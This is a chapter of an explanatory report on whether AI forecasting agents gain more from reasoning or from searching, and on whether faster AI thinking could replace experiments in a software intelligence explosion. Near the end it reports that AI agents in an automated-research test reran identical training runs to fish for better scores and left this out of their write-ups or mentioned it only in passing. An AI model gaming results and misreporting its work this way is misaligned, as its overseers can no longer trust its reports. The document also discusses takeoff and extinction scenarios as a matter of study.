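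When neither the question nor a model's training contains enough information to determine the answer, the data-processing inequality implies that no model, old or new, could do better without more facts. But accuracy that stays flat with longer reasoning does not prove that a model has reached this limit. The model may have learned the fact and fail to retrieve it, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did before Gekhman and colleagues gave it filler text to process.

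A cleaner test would train a model on a large set of invented facts and leave out others of the same kind. If the model failed on a fact from its training, better training or more reasoning might still recover it. The model should do no better than guessing on the omitted facts, however long it reasoned.

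## When AI forecasters gain from more compute, is it from reasoning or from searching?

A forecasting agent is a language model that can look things up before it answers. Given a question such as whether Nigerian university lecturers will go on strike by December, it writes a search query, reads some of the results, works out what it still needs to know and searches again before giving a probability. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues describe agents that typically spend five or six minutes on a question and use their search and reading tools 10 to 20 times. Each agent sees 50 to 300 search snippets, reads 5 to 20 pages in full and costs between $0.15 and $0.50 per forecast.

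More compute can let such an agent reason more, search more or both, because part of its reasoning is about what to look up next. In the BrowseComp-Plus test described earlier, extra effort helped GPT-5 mini only when it had a search tool, but the documents in that test contained the answer. A forecaster can find only clues, however well it searches, because the event has not happened yet.

### Testing forecasters on the past

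Researchers who ask about future events may wait months to score the answers, and by then they can't repeat the test under the same conditions. They can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened, but after the model's training data ends, and letting the agent search only an archive of pages saved before the forecast date. Because the archive never changes, they can run many agents, or one agent at many settings, on the same questions and evidence.

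The archive has to be frozen because ordinary search engines can reveal events that happened after the simulated date. *FutureSim* tried a commercial search service that could filter results by date. On a simulated 30 January 2026, an agent asked it about the favourites for the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. The service returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medal winners of the race on 8 February, so *FutureSim* used a stored collection of 7.36 million news articles instead. A model's training data can also reveal outcomes. Liptay and colleagues could not test Claude Opus 4.7 on their questions, which had resolved by December 2025, because its training data ran to January 2026.

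### Effort and searching rise together

*FutureSim* uses 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, such as who would be sworn in as prime minister of Nepal. Agents can give up to five possible answers to each question, each with a probability, and revise them as the simulated days pass. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the answer the agent rated most likely is right.

When the developers ran GPT 5.5 at all five reasoning settings, from none to extra high, accuracy rose with effort up to the high setting, then levelled off. But the model also used its tools far more at high effort than at lower settings, so the result doesn't show whether it gained from thinking more or reading more.

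The agents' probabilities give some evidence that reasoning itself helped. *FutureSim* scores them from −1 to 1, with 0 for making no forecast. With reasoning switched off, GPT 5.5 scored far below zero, although its accuracy was not as bad. Other models with readable reasoning used many tokens to decide what probability to give, which suggests that reasoning helps a model judge how confident to be. But an agent that doesn't reason probably also searches badly, which could also explain GPT 5.5's low score.

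Four other tests kept GPT 5.5 at extra-high effort and changed the evidence it could get or the way it worked.

| Test | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full simulation, but no news after the first day | 17.9% |
| Full simulation, with news arriving daily | 24.8% |
| Each question answered afresh one day before it resolved, with a single search | About half of 31.2% |
| Each question answered afresh one day before it resolved, with full search | 31.2% |

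The 6.9-percentage-point difference between the first two rows is the benefit of waiting for news and then finding it. Without fresh news, the agent still had almost three simulated months to reconsider its forecasts and search the old articles. In that time it mainly became more confident, and its probability score eventually fell below zero.

Answering afresh did better than the full simulation even though the agent could read everything published up to the day before a question resolved in both cases, so access to news can't explain the difference. In the simulation, the agent had to divide its attention among hundreds of questions and already had earlier forecasts, and agents seem to have trouble abandoning bad ones. When the developers started five models from the same poor set of forecasts, none recovered even to a score of zero by the end. When GPT 5.5 answered afresh, it found the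 right answer more often, but its probability score did not noticeably improve because it spread its probabilities badly over the possible answers.

The largest difference was between one search and many, where accuracy doubled. The single search used the question's title as the query, whereas the full agent could read the results and decide what to look for next. Making that decision takes reasoning, so searching alone doesn't explain the doubling. The comparison does show how much accuracy an agent loses when it can't use its reasoning to choose the evidence.

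### Different models with the same evidence

Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting, separated research from judgement more directly. Their 2026 benchmark, Bench to the Future 2, has 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 and an archive of about 10,100 web pages per question. They first let agents based on four models do their own research, then gave the same models summaries that another system had already gathered, with no way to search further. The table gives Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

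| Model | Own research | Fixed summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus did best when it could search and came second when all four agents had the same summaries, so its lead came largely from finding better evidence. Liptay and colleagues state that the agents did significantly worse with the summaries, but only Opus's score got much worse. The other three agents' scores changed by 0.005 or less. With the summaries, those three were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but their probabilities matched the actual frequencies less closely, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

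Even for Opus, missing facts may not explain the entire loss of 0.022, because an agent that searches ten times also thinks ten times, while a model given a summary reads it once and answers.

The same benchmark provides good evidence that judgement matters. With the summaries and prompt held fixed, replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the score from 0.138 to 0.129. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better on these summaries when the prompt included forecasting advice (0.129) than when it only asked for a probability (0.141). The advice contained no facts about the questions, but it moved Gemini from well behind Opus, which did its own research, to slightly ahead.

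Advice in the prompt does not always help. Opus scored 0.131 as a researcher with either prompt. *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's survey of AI forecasting, describes a 2025 experiment with 38 prompts and four models in which no prompt significantly improved accuracy. Gains from a better model or prompt also don't show what longer thinking would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro may simply make better use of the same amount of thought.

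Averaging also improved the scores. On the 1,367 questions that every agent completed, the mean of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best single agent. Liptay and colleagues' best system reached 0.119. Lower noise probably explains part of the gain from averaging, as it did for human crowds. But each agent had done its own research, so the average also combined four sets of evidence. The best system's gain is even harder to attribute to a single cause, because the techniques the researchers list include repeated runs, forecasts of related questions and corrections for past biases.

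### What a failed forecast can show

To find the limit of what an agent could do, Liptay and colleagues also ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 questions that an earlier model had answered badly or inconsistently. On 89 questions, all eight runs were on the wrong side of 50%. On 36, all eight were on the right side, and on the other 75 the runs disagreed.

The runs can't show whether the 89 questions were impossible to answer with any amount of thinking or were just too hard for Opus. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events, and 20 of them happen. On those 20 questions, the forecaster will be on the wrong side of 50% in every run, however many runs there are, without having made a mistake. A poor forecaster who overlooked an important document would produce the same record on those questions. Choosing questions that an earlier model got wrong makes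 the problem worse, because it selects for surprising outcomes.

*FutureSim* has the same difficulty. In one set of runs with its four best models, 229 of the 330 questions had no correct final answer in any run. Some of these questions may have been impossible to predict, and a better agent might have found the answers to others.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made better forecasts than Gemini 3.0 Pro from the same evidence, which proves that 3.0 Pro had not reached the limit of what that evidence could support. A failure to improve, such as the flat accuracy on factual questions in the previous section, is much weaker evidence that a forecaster has reached the limit.

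Experts can sometimes recognise a reasoning error in a single case. Liptay and colleagues asked experienced forecasters to examine 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts, some chosen for their raw error and others because the best system had done much better. In one case, the Nigerian lecturers' union had begun a two-week warning strike and threatened an indefinite one. Opus gave a 72% chance of a qualifying strike, relying heavily on the union president's statement that there would be "no going back". It had also read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final analysis. The best system gave 30%, and no qualifying strike took place.

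The experts found serious errors of this kind in 24 of the 130 forecasts and judged most of the rest high quality. This suggests faulty reasoning caused only a minority of even the worst misses. However, the researchers counted only errors that the agent repeated in a second run, so they could easily have left out a mistake that it made half the time.

### Repeating the final step

FutureSearch later measured how much an agent's forecasts vary between runs because it finds different information, and how much because it judges the same information differently. The company froze everything an agent had gathered and repeated only the final forecasting step. *Forecasting accuracy scales with research* (2026) reports that, across three comparisons, this step accounted for 22% to 29% of the variance between full runs.

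How best to repeat an attempt depends on which steps cause the variance. If the final step causes a quarter of it, repeating that step four times on the same evidence and averaging the results would cut the total variance by about 19%. Averaging four complete runs, each with its own research, would cut it by 75%.

However, the variance between runs leaves out any error that all the runs share. If an agent always takes politicians' threats too literally, repeating its final step will give similar forecasts each time, and its judgement will look reliable. The other 71% to 78% of the variance also partly reflects reasoning, since the agent has to decide what to search for and when to stop.

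In a second experiment, the company tested how much agents gain from facts that other agents have found. It extracted 52,000 statements of fact from the written explanations of 4,517 earlier forecasts and discarded the reasoning and probabilities. One statement was that a bill in the US Congress had reached a committee by a certain date. The company then showed an agent its own earlier forecast and the statements relevant to that question, and asked it to update the forecast. No agent received facts it had contributed itself or facts from after the forecast date.

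Claude Opus 5, the best single agent on the company's leaderboard, improved its Brier score by 0.0022. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 0.0166, and did significantly better than when the company asked it to reconsider without new information. This difference is consistent with a separate comparison on 32 questions, where a judge, probably a language model, identified the facts that largely settled the answer. Opus 5 alone found 23.7% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 7.5%.

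A shared library helps because some facts are hard to find. If each research run has a 5% chance of finding a particular fact, an agent working alone would nearly always miss it, and it would take 14 runs to have a better than 50% chance that at least one finds it.

The company concludes from these results that the bottleneck is search, not reasoning. That is a reasonable description of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Opus 5 improved by only 0.0022 when given 52,000 extra facts. That is about a quarter of what the newer Gemini gained over the older one on fixed summaries, although the two tests used different questions. The company also says that leading models make similarly well-calibrated forecasts when they have the same findings. But in its earlier benchmark, scores on the same summaries ranged from 0.141 to 0.163, about two-thirds as wide as the range when the agents did their own research.

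### Search, supervision and a simple correction

The investment firm Bridgewater tested the parts of its AIA Forecaster separately, which gives another way to compare the causes. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports the system's scores on ForecastBench, a set of questions that human superforecasters had also answered. Lower scores are better. Without search, the system scored 0.1230. With a fixed set of three queries per question, it scored between 0.1174 and 0.1217, depending on the search provider. When the model could choose each query after reading earlier results, it scored between 0.1140 and 0.1182.

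The benefit of search varied widely with the questions. On ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, search cut the score from 0.116 to 0.085. Alur and colleagues also tested the system in August 2025 on live markets, whose outcomes could not have leaked. On the 64 markets that soon closed, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search is much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always forecasting 50%, so the model must often have been confidently wrong about things that had changed since its training.

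Some earlier studies found no benefit from search. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to crude searching and partly to the practice of including the market price, which already summarises much of the news, in the question. In their test, giving the model the price without search closed about 42% of the gap between searching and not searching.

The system runs ten agents on each question, and its developers also compared ways of combining the forecasts. A simple average scored 0.1140. When a supervising model read all ten forecasts and reasoned to a final answer, the score worsened to 0.1168, apparently because the supervisor gave too much weight to unusual opinions. When the supervisor instead looked for disagreements and ran new searches to settle them, the score improved to 0.1125. This is one of the clearest signs that searching again can help more than thinking again. But the searching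 supervisor also had the advantage that the system used its answer only when it was highly confident, and otherwise kept the simple average.

In the last step, Alur and colleagues corrected for language models' tendency to hedge, using no new evidence or further reasoning. They pushed every forecast away from 50% with a fixed formula that multiplies the logarithm of the odds by the square root of 3, so a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. This corrected an error in judgement that remained after ten agents had searched and reasoned at length. It improved the average forecast's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, and that gain of 0.0064 is more than two-thirds of what search had added on the same questions.

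### When news makes forecasts worse

More evidence can also hurt a forecaster who handles it badly. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 prediction-market questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets found by searching for the question's text. The models could not run their own searches. The table shows the four models' average accuracy in each field.

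| Field | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all fields, accuracy fell slightly, from 64% to 62%. Each field had only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy in that field by four points, and some of these differences are probably chance. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, rose from 63% to 66%.

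The accuracy figures are also safer to use than the study's Brier scores. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly, but its listed Brier score is 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The researchers may have treated a model's confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

Two examples show how news can mislead a model. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model without news answered no, because such policies take time. After it was given headlines suggesting that higher tariffs were likely, it answered yes and was wrong. Another question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. With news, it took it to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show, because most of the snippets were about that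 event.

In both cases the model had enough knowledge to answer correctly before it read anything, and better reasoning about the snippets would have preserved that answer. The study is therefore a better test of the effect of poorly chosen evidence than of the value of search. An agent that detected the confusion over MATS could have searched again.

### Results from newer models

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models released up to mid-2026 on 230 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. Each model forecast the same event on several dates, with and without tools for searching news and running calculations. The tools improved the scores of all 12. GPT-5.5's Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better, fell from 0.698 to 0.564.

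The repeated dates also show that waiting helped mainly when the models had access to news and there was new evidence to find. Without tools, their average score stayed close to 0.769 from the first third of an event's life to the last. With tools, it improved from 0.670 to 0.606, even though each forecast started from scratch. Between successive forecasts, the score improved by an average of 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

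In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight models, including late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. Search helped all eight, whether it covered stored news, filtered web pages or both. The best Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, was about 0.20 without tools and about 0.17 with them. On the 54 questions that had a market price, the leading agents did about as well as the market.

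Models that read more pages generally gained more from search, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between pages read and gain. The gain was only weakly related to how well a model forecast without search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained less from search than the average model. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read the most and gained enough to join the leading group.

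Eight models are too few to prove that reading more pages would help any one of them, and Ye and colleagues found a weaker pattern. Among their 12 models, improvement over time had a correlation of 0.31 with the number of searches and 0.49 with the number of articles opened. The correlation was 0.74 with how much new evidence a model wrote in its notes, probably because opening a page only helps if the model notices what matters in it.

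The newest agents still make errors of judgement. Wang and colleagues found that, with or without search, agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions. Some of those outcomes must have been real surprises. In other cases the agents trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

### Changing the effort setting

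Few studies have varied one forecasting agent's reasoning effort. Besides the *FutureSim* test, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 Polymarket questions. An ordinary agent that alternated between thinking and searching did markedly worse at low effort. Performance dropped less with the researchers' own method, in which the agent calculates a starting probability from a quantitative model, such as one of how far a share price usually moves in a week, then multiplies the odds by a stated amount for each further piece of evidence.

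As in *FutureSim*, the number of searches could vary with effort, so the test does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of searching. Cao and colleagues found that more searching is not always better. In a small test with 37 events, an agent that chose its quantitative model first and then looked up the numbers it needed made 11.7 searches on average, and its starting probabilities scored 0.0802. An agent that searched first and then chose a model made 23.9 searches on average, and its starting probabilities scored worse, at 0.0882.

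In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort forecast worse than Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote about one twenty-sixth as much. Their Brier scores on 300 questions were 0.433 and 0.227. Because these are two different models, the comparison can't show whether GPT-5.2 would have done better at a lower effort setting.

FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* compares each model with itself at different effort settings. The company ran several models on Deep Research Bench, a set of more than 150 web research tasks such as finding a dataset or checking a claim.

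| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Cost per task, low | Cost per task, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 | $0.39 |

Only Opus 4.6 improved. The company says the other models didn't because models with more time doubt good findings and chase marginal sources. But these tasks ask for facts that already exist, so they test web research rather than forecasting. The differences are at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance with this many tasks, and the company gives no margins of error. The company also sells web research and uses these results to explain its own choice of settings. The table is stronger evidence that high effort costs more than it is that high effort makes results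 worse.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied a forecaster's reasoning effort while keeping its evidence fixed. The tests that varied effort did not limit the agent's searches, and the tests that used fixed summaries varied the model or the prompt instead of effort.

The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could run an agent on each question at low and high effort, saving every page it read. They would then give each collection of pages to the same model, without tools, and ask for forecasts at low and high effort. If high effort improved the forecast from either collection, that gain would come from deliberation. If the pages gathered at high effort led to better forecasts at both settings, that gain would come from better research. The two could also interact, for example if only a high-effort forecaster could benefit from the larger collection.

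Researchers would need to run each combination several times to distinguish an improvement in the typical forecast from a reduction in noise. They would also need many questions, because the differences may be small. Bench to the Future 2 would be large enough, since Liptay and colleagues report that it can detect a difference of 0.004 in the Brier score.

The model should receive the original pages rather than a summary. Writing a summary requires deciding which facts matter, and that decision is part of the reasoning the experiment is meant to measure.

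## Can faster thinking replace experiments in AI research?

A forecaster usually has to wait for events, but an AI researcher can produce new evidence by running an experiment. How fast AI could improve itself depends partly on how many experiments it would need to run and how long they would take.

The argument for a fast takeoff is that AI can increasingly do AI research. A better AI is a better researcher, so it could build its successor sooner, and the successor could build the next one sooner still. The result would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI software improves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

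Progress would accelerate only if ideas became harder to find slowly enough. Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double their own productivity, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research, the second takes 15 months and progress slows down.

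Both calculations treat research as if it were all thinking. In practice researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and this takes time and computing power, or compute. Suppose 60% of a project is thinking and 40% is waiting for results. If t is the share of thinking, w the share of waiting, s the increase in thinking speed and e the number of experiments as a fraction of the original number, the whole project speeds up by:

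1 / (t / s + w × e)

| Speed of thinking | Experiments needed | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | The same number | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 times | The same number | 2.5 times |
| 100 times | Half as many | 4.9 times |
| 100 times | A tenth as many | 22 times |
| 100 times | Twice as many | 1.2 times |

Once thinking is 100 times faster, speeding it up further helps very little, and progress depends almost entirely on the number of experiments. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use it to argue that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do would make little difference to overall progress. The last row of the table also matters, because a fast researcher with poor judgement may waste experiments.

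### How thought can save experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. In an online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they agree that very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but argue that such thinkers would find ways to wait less. They might realise that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many rough tests at once, or combine several tests into one whose results are harder to interpret.

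Testing several changes at once can greatly reduce the number of training runs. For example, a team that wants to know whether each of seven changes to a training method helps could train one model with no changes and one with each change, and do this four times to average out random variation, for a total of 32 runs. Or it could train just eight models, each with a different mixture of changes, so that every change appears in four models and every pair of changes appears together in two. Comparing the four models that have a change with the four that don't would estimate its effect as precisely as the 32 runs would. If waiting time fell in proportion to the number of runs, the project in the table would go 9.4 times as fast. The method can mislead if some changes help only in combination, so the team needs to judge beforehand whether that is likely.

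Yudkowsky and Soares also give historical examples, which support their argument less clearly. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Astronomers had measured the drift decades earlier, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers confirmed that the sun bends starlight. But in 1911 Einstein had used an earlier version of the theory to predict only about half as much bending. He corrected the figure in 1915 without a new observation of starlight, which supports their argument, but anyone who trusted his reasoning before then would have had the wrong number. Einstein's theory is also remembered because it was right, while many elegant theories that fitted the old data turned out to be wrong and were forgotten.

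The Human Genome Project is their example of people working on a bottleneck until they remove it. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, and it finished two years early. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. Developing those methods took most of the project, so the total time saved was modest.

Space probes are a better analogy for expensive AI experiments. Engineers can't easily repair a probe after launch, so they plan far more carefully than most programmers do and fit in as many instruments as they can. People replace trials with thought when trials are expensive, and economists have a formula for how far AI researchers could do the same.

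### The CES production function

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function usually relates an economy's output to its labour and capital. For AI research, let L be the amount of thinking by people and machines, K the compute available for experiments, and Y the pace of software progress, each relative to its level today. Then:

Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, gives the initial importance of compute. With equal weights (a = 0.5), a 1% increase in either input at first raises the pace by about 0.5%. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so enough thinking could make up for having no experiments. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which is K^0.5 × L^0.5 with equal weights. A hundredfold increase in thinking then makes progress ten times faster,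 and there is no upper limit on how much more thinking can raise the pace.

When ρ is below zero, Y has a ceiling. As L grows with compute fixed, the term with L in it shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches a^(1/ρ). The table shows the pace of progress with equal weights and today's compute.

| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
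| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If ρ is −1 and compute has a weight of 0.4, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law and gives the speed-up of 2.5 from the project example. The project example therefore assumes poor substitution, because it fixes the number of experiments. If ρ is nearer zero, researchers can reorganise their work to get more out of the same compute through better thinking.

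### Would compute hold research back?

Economists have found values of ρ from about −1.2 to −0.15 in ordinary industries. With equal weights, those values put the ceiling between just under 2 and about 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has cited a 2014 study of US manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, whose estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace. Epoch used this estimate to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

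Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that economists' estimates come from much smaller changes than the ones at issue, since factories never had a thousand times as much labour for the same machinery. Another is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so experiments need less compute. Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that AI companies could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year without more hardware.

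Davidson also says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until thinking has increased by about five orders of magnitude. The table doesn't fully support this. With 1,000 times as much thinking, progress is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. That difference could determine whether society has months or years to adapt.

Some readers of Davidson's argument objected instead that the formula itself is too pessimistic. One imagined an AI company with today's chips and a single researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a typical employee. Someone in that world could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob, which is plainly wrong, since ordinary companies already do far better. Davidson replied that the calculation must start from a point where neither researchers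 nor compute is already a severe bottleneck. Bob could not use the chips he had, whereas real companies spend heavily on both researchers and compute.

The same reader had a stronger argument from history. Compute for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while research labour had grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the two had been equally important at the start and ρ were −0.4, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that 1% more of it would speed up progress by only about 0.02%, yet companies keep buying it. Davidson found this convincing against the simple version of the formula. Others pointed out that compute had also become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so companies would have bought more of it even if it were a poor substitute for labour.

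The historical argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments large enough to be informative, rather than compute in general. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the compute that goes into training a leading model. A company with enough compute to train ten leading models can run 1,000 such experiments. If its compute grows tenfold but leading models also need ten times as much compute, it can still run only 1,000. Davidson guessed that this number had fallen slightly over the previous decade. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which he took as a sign that large experiments were not the main constraint. A reader replied that individual companies may have kept up the number of large experiments by spending more, and Davidson was not confident about the trend.

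Reducing the compute needed for experiments helps only if researchers need models of a certain ability, rather than training runs of a certain size, to test their ideas. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges that some algorithmic advances work better with more compute and data, and that software might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing. It says this could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. This is a large concession from the optimists about speed, because the stock of chips hardly grows during such an explosion.

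Some experiments also have to run in sequence. If each of 20 experiments takes three days and its design depends on the previous result, the series takes 60 days, even if the company has a million idle chips. Davidson accepted that this would slow research somewhat but doubted that it would cap the pace, because in other sciences adding research effort has always helped at least a little.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI research well enough to settle the dispute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For example, a company could randomly vary the AI assistance and the compute that its research teams receive. If extra assistance barely helped teams short of compute, that would be evidence for a low ceiling.

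### Experience and training data

Research also requires skill at choosing experiments, often called research taste. One reader objected to Davidson that people acquire this skill through experience, and that it goes out of date as a field advances. An AI could learn from old papers which experiments used to be worth running, but it could learn what works at the frontier only from experiments there. Better reasoning would help it learn more from each result, but it would still need those results.

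Davidson's answer was that copies of an AI can share experience. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to make one advance, a human expert might be closely involved in ten of them, whereas an AI could learn from all 1,000. This would give AI an advantage even if experiments limited the overall pace. But the AI would have to be able to turn a few thousand results into good judgement, and today's models need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill.

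In a later analysis, Forethought treats this weakness as a serious problem. Today's models can work with the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and AI may be worse at using the new design than the old one. AI could write the missing tutorials and practice problems itself, but that would take time and compute. Forethought calls this extra time and compute a "paradigm tax".

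Companies now improve training data largely by collecting what skilled people already know, for instance by paying experts to demonstrate their work or having models rebuild software that people wrote. An AI better than all the experts would have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, because it can be easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

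Forethought doubts that these slowdowns would prevent acceleration, because they apply at every step. In the earlier example, doublings took 12, 9 and about 7 months. If missing data made each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and would still get shorter. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. But the conclusion depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant. If the multiplier instead grew by a third with each doubling, from 1.5 to 2 and so on, each doubling in the example would take as long as the one before. Forethought also thinks a shortage of data on skills such as research taste could delay the automation of AI research in the first place. AI would also need data from outside the laboratory to learn jobs elsewhere in the economy.

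### Tests of AI researchers

Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents a research question, money and chips, and let them work on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics chip and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

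Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but made training much slower. After adjusting for that, Epoch put the figure at 15%, and even this seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. In its working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points without any real improvement. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

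By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several experiments failed. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

These attempts are the best evidence on whether the agents lacked information or judgement. Sol and Fable 5 had to discover the method, and 3,000 hours of computing may not have produced enough evidence for that. Agents that had the paper didn't need to discover the method, but they still fell short. Fable 5.1's decision in particular looks like poor judgement. Someone who knows that a published method works should take a few failed runs as a sign of a mistake in the code or settings, and look for it before giving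 up. But the agents may still have lacked some information, because papers rarely record every practical detail and researchers have to find the rest by trial and error.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set less clearly defined problems. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that an agent could not find the answers online. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

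The agent did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers rejected its papers, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed research directions much like the human authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half the money for the model unspent.

This agent could have gathered more evidence but chose not to. Kirgis and colleagues had also told it to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, those reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its results. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

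These failures were mainly due to poor judgement, but more thinking time might not have prevented them, since the agent finished early. It may have lacked the research taste that people develop through years of failed projects. In that case, a faster copy of the agent would make the same poor choices sooner, but training could supply the missing experience.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are also known sceptics of explosive AI progress, a possible bias they acknowledge. The research team disagrees on whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early conclusions.

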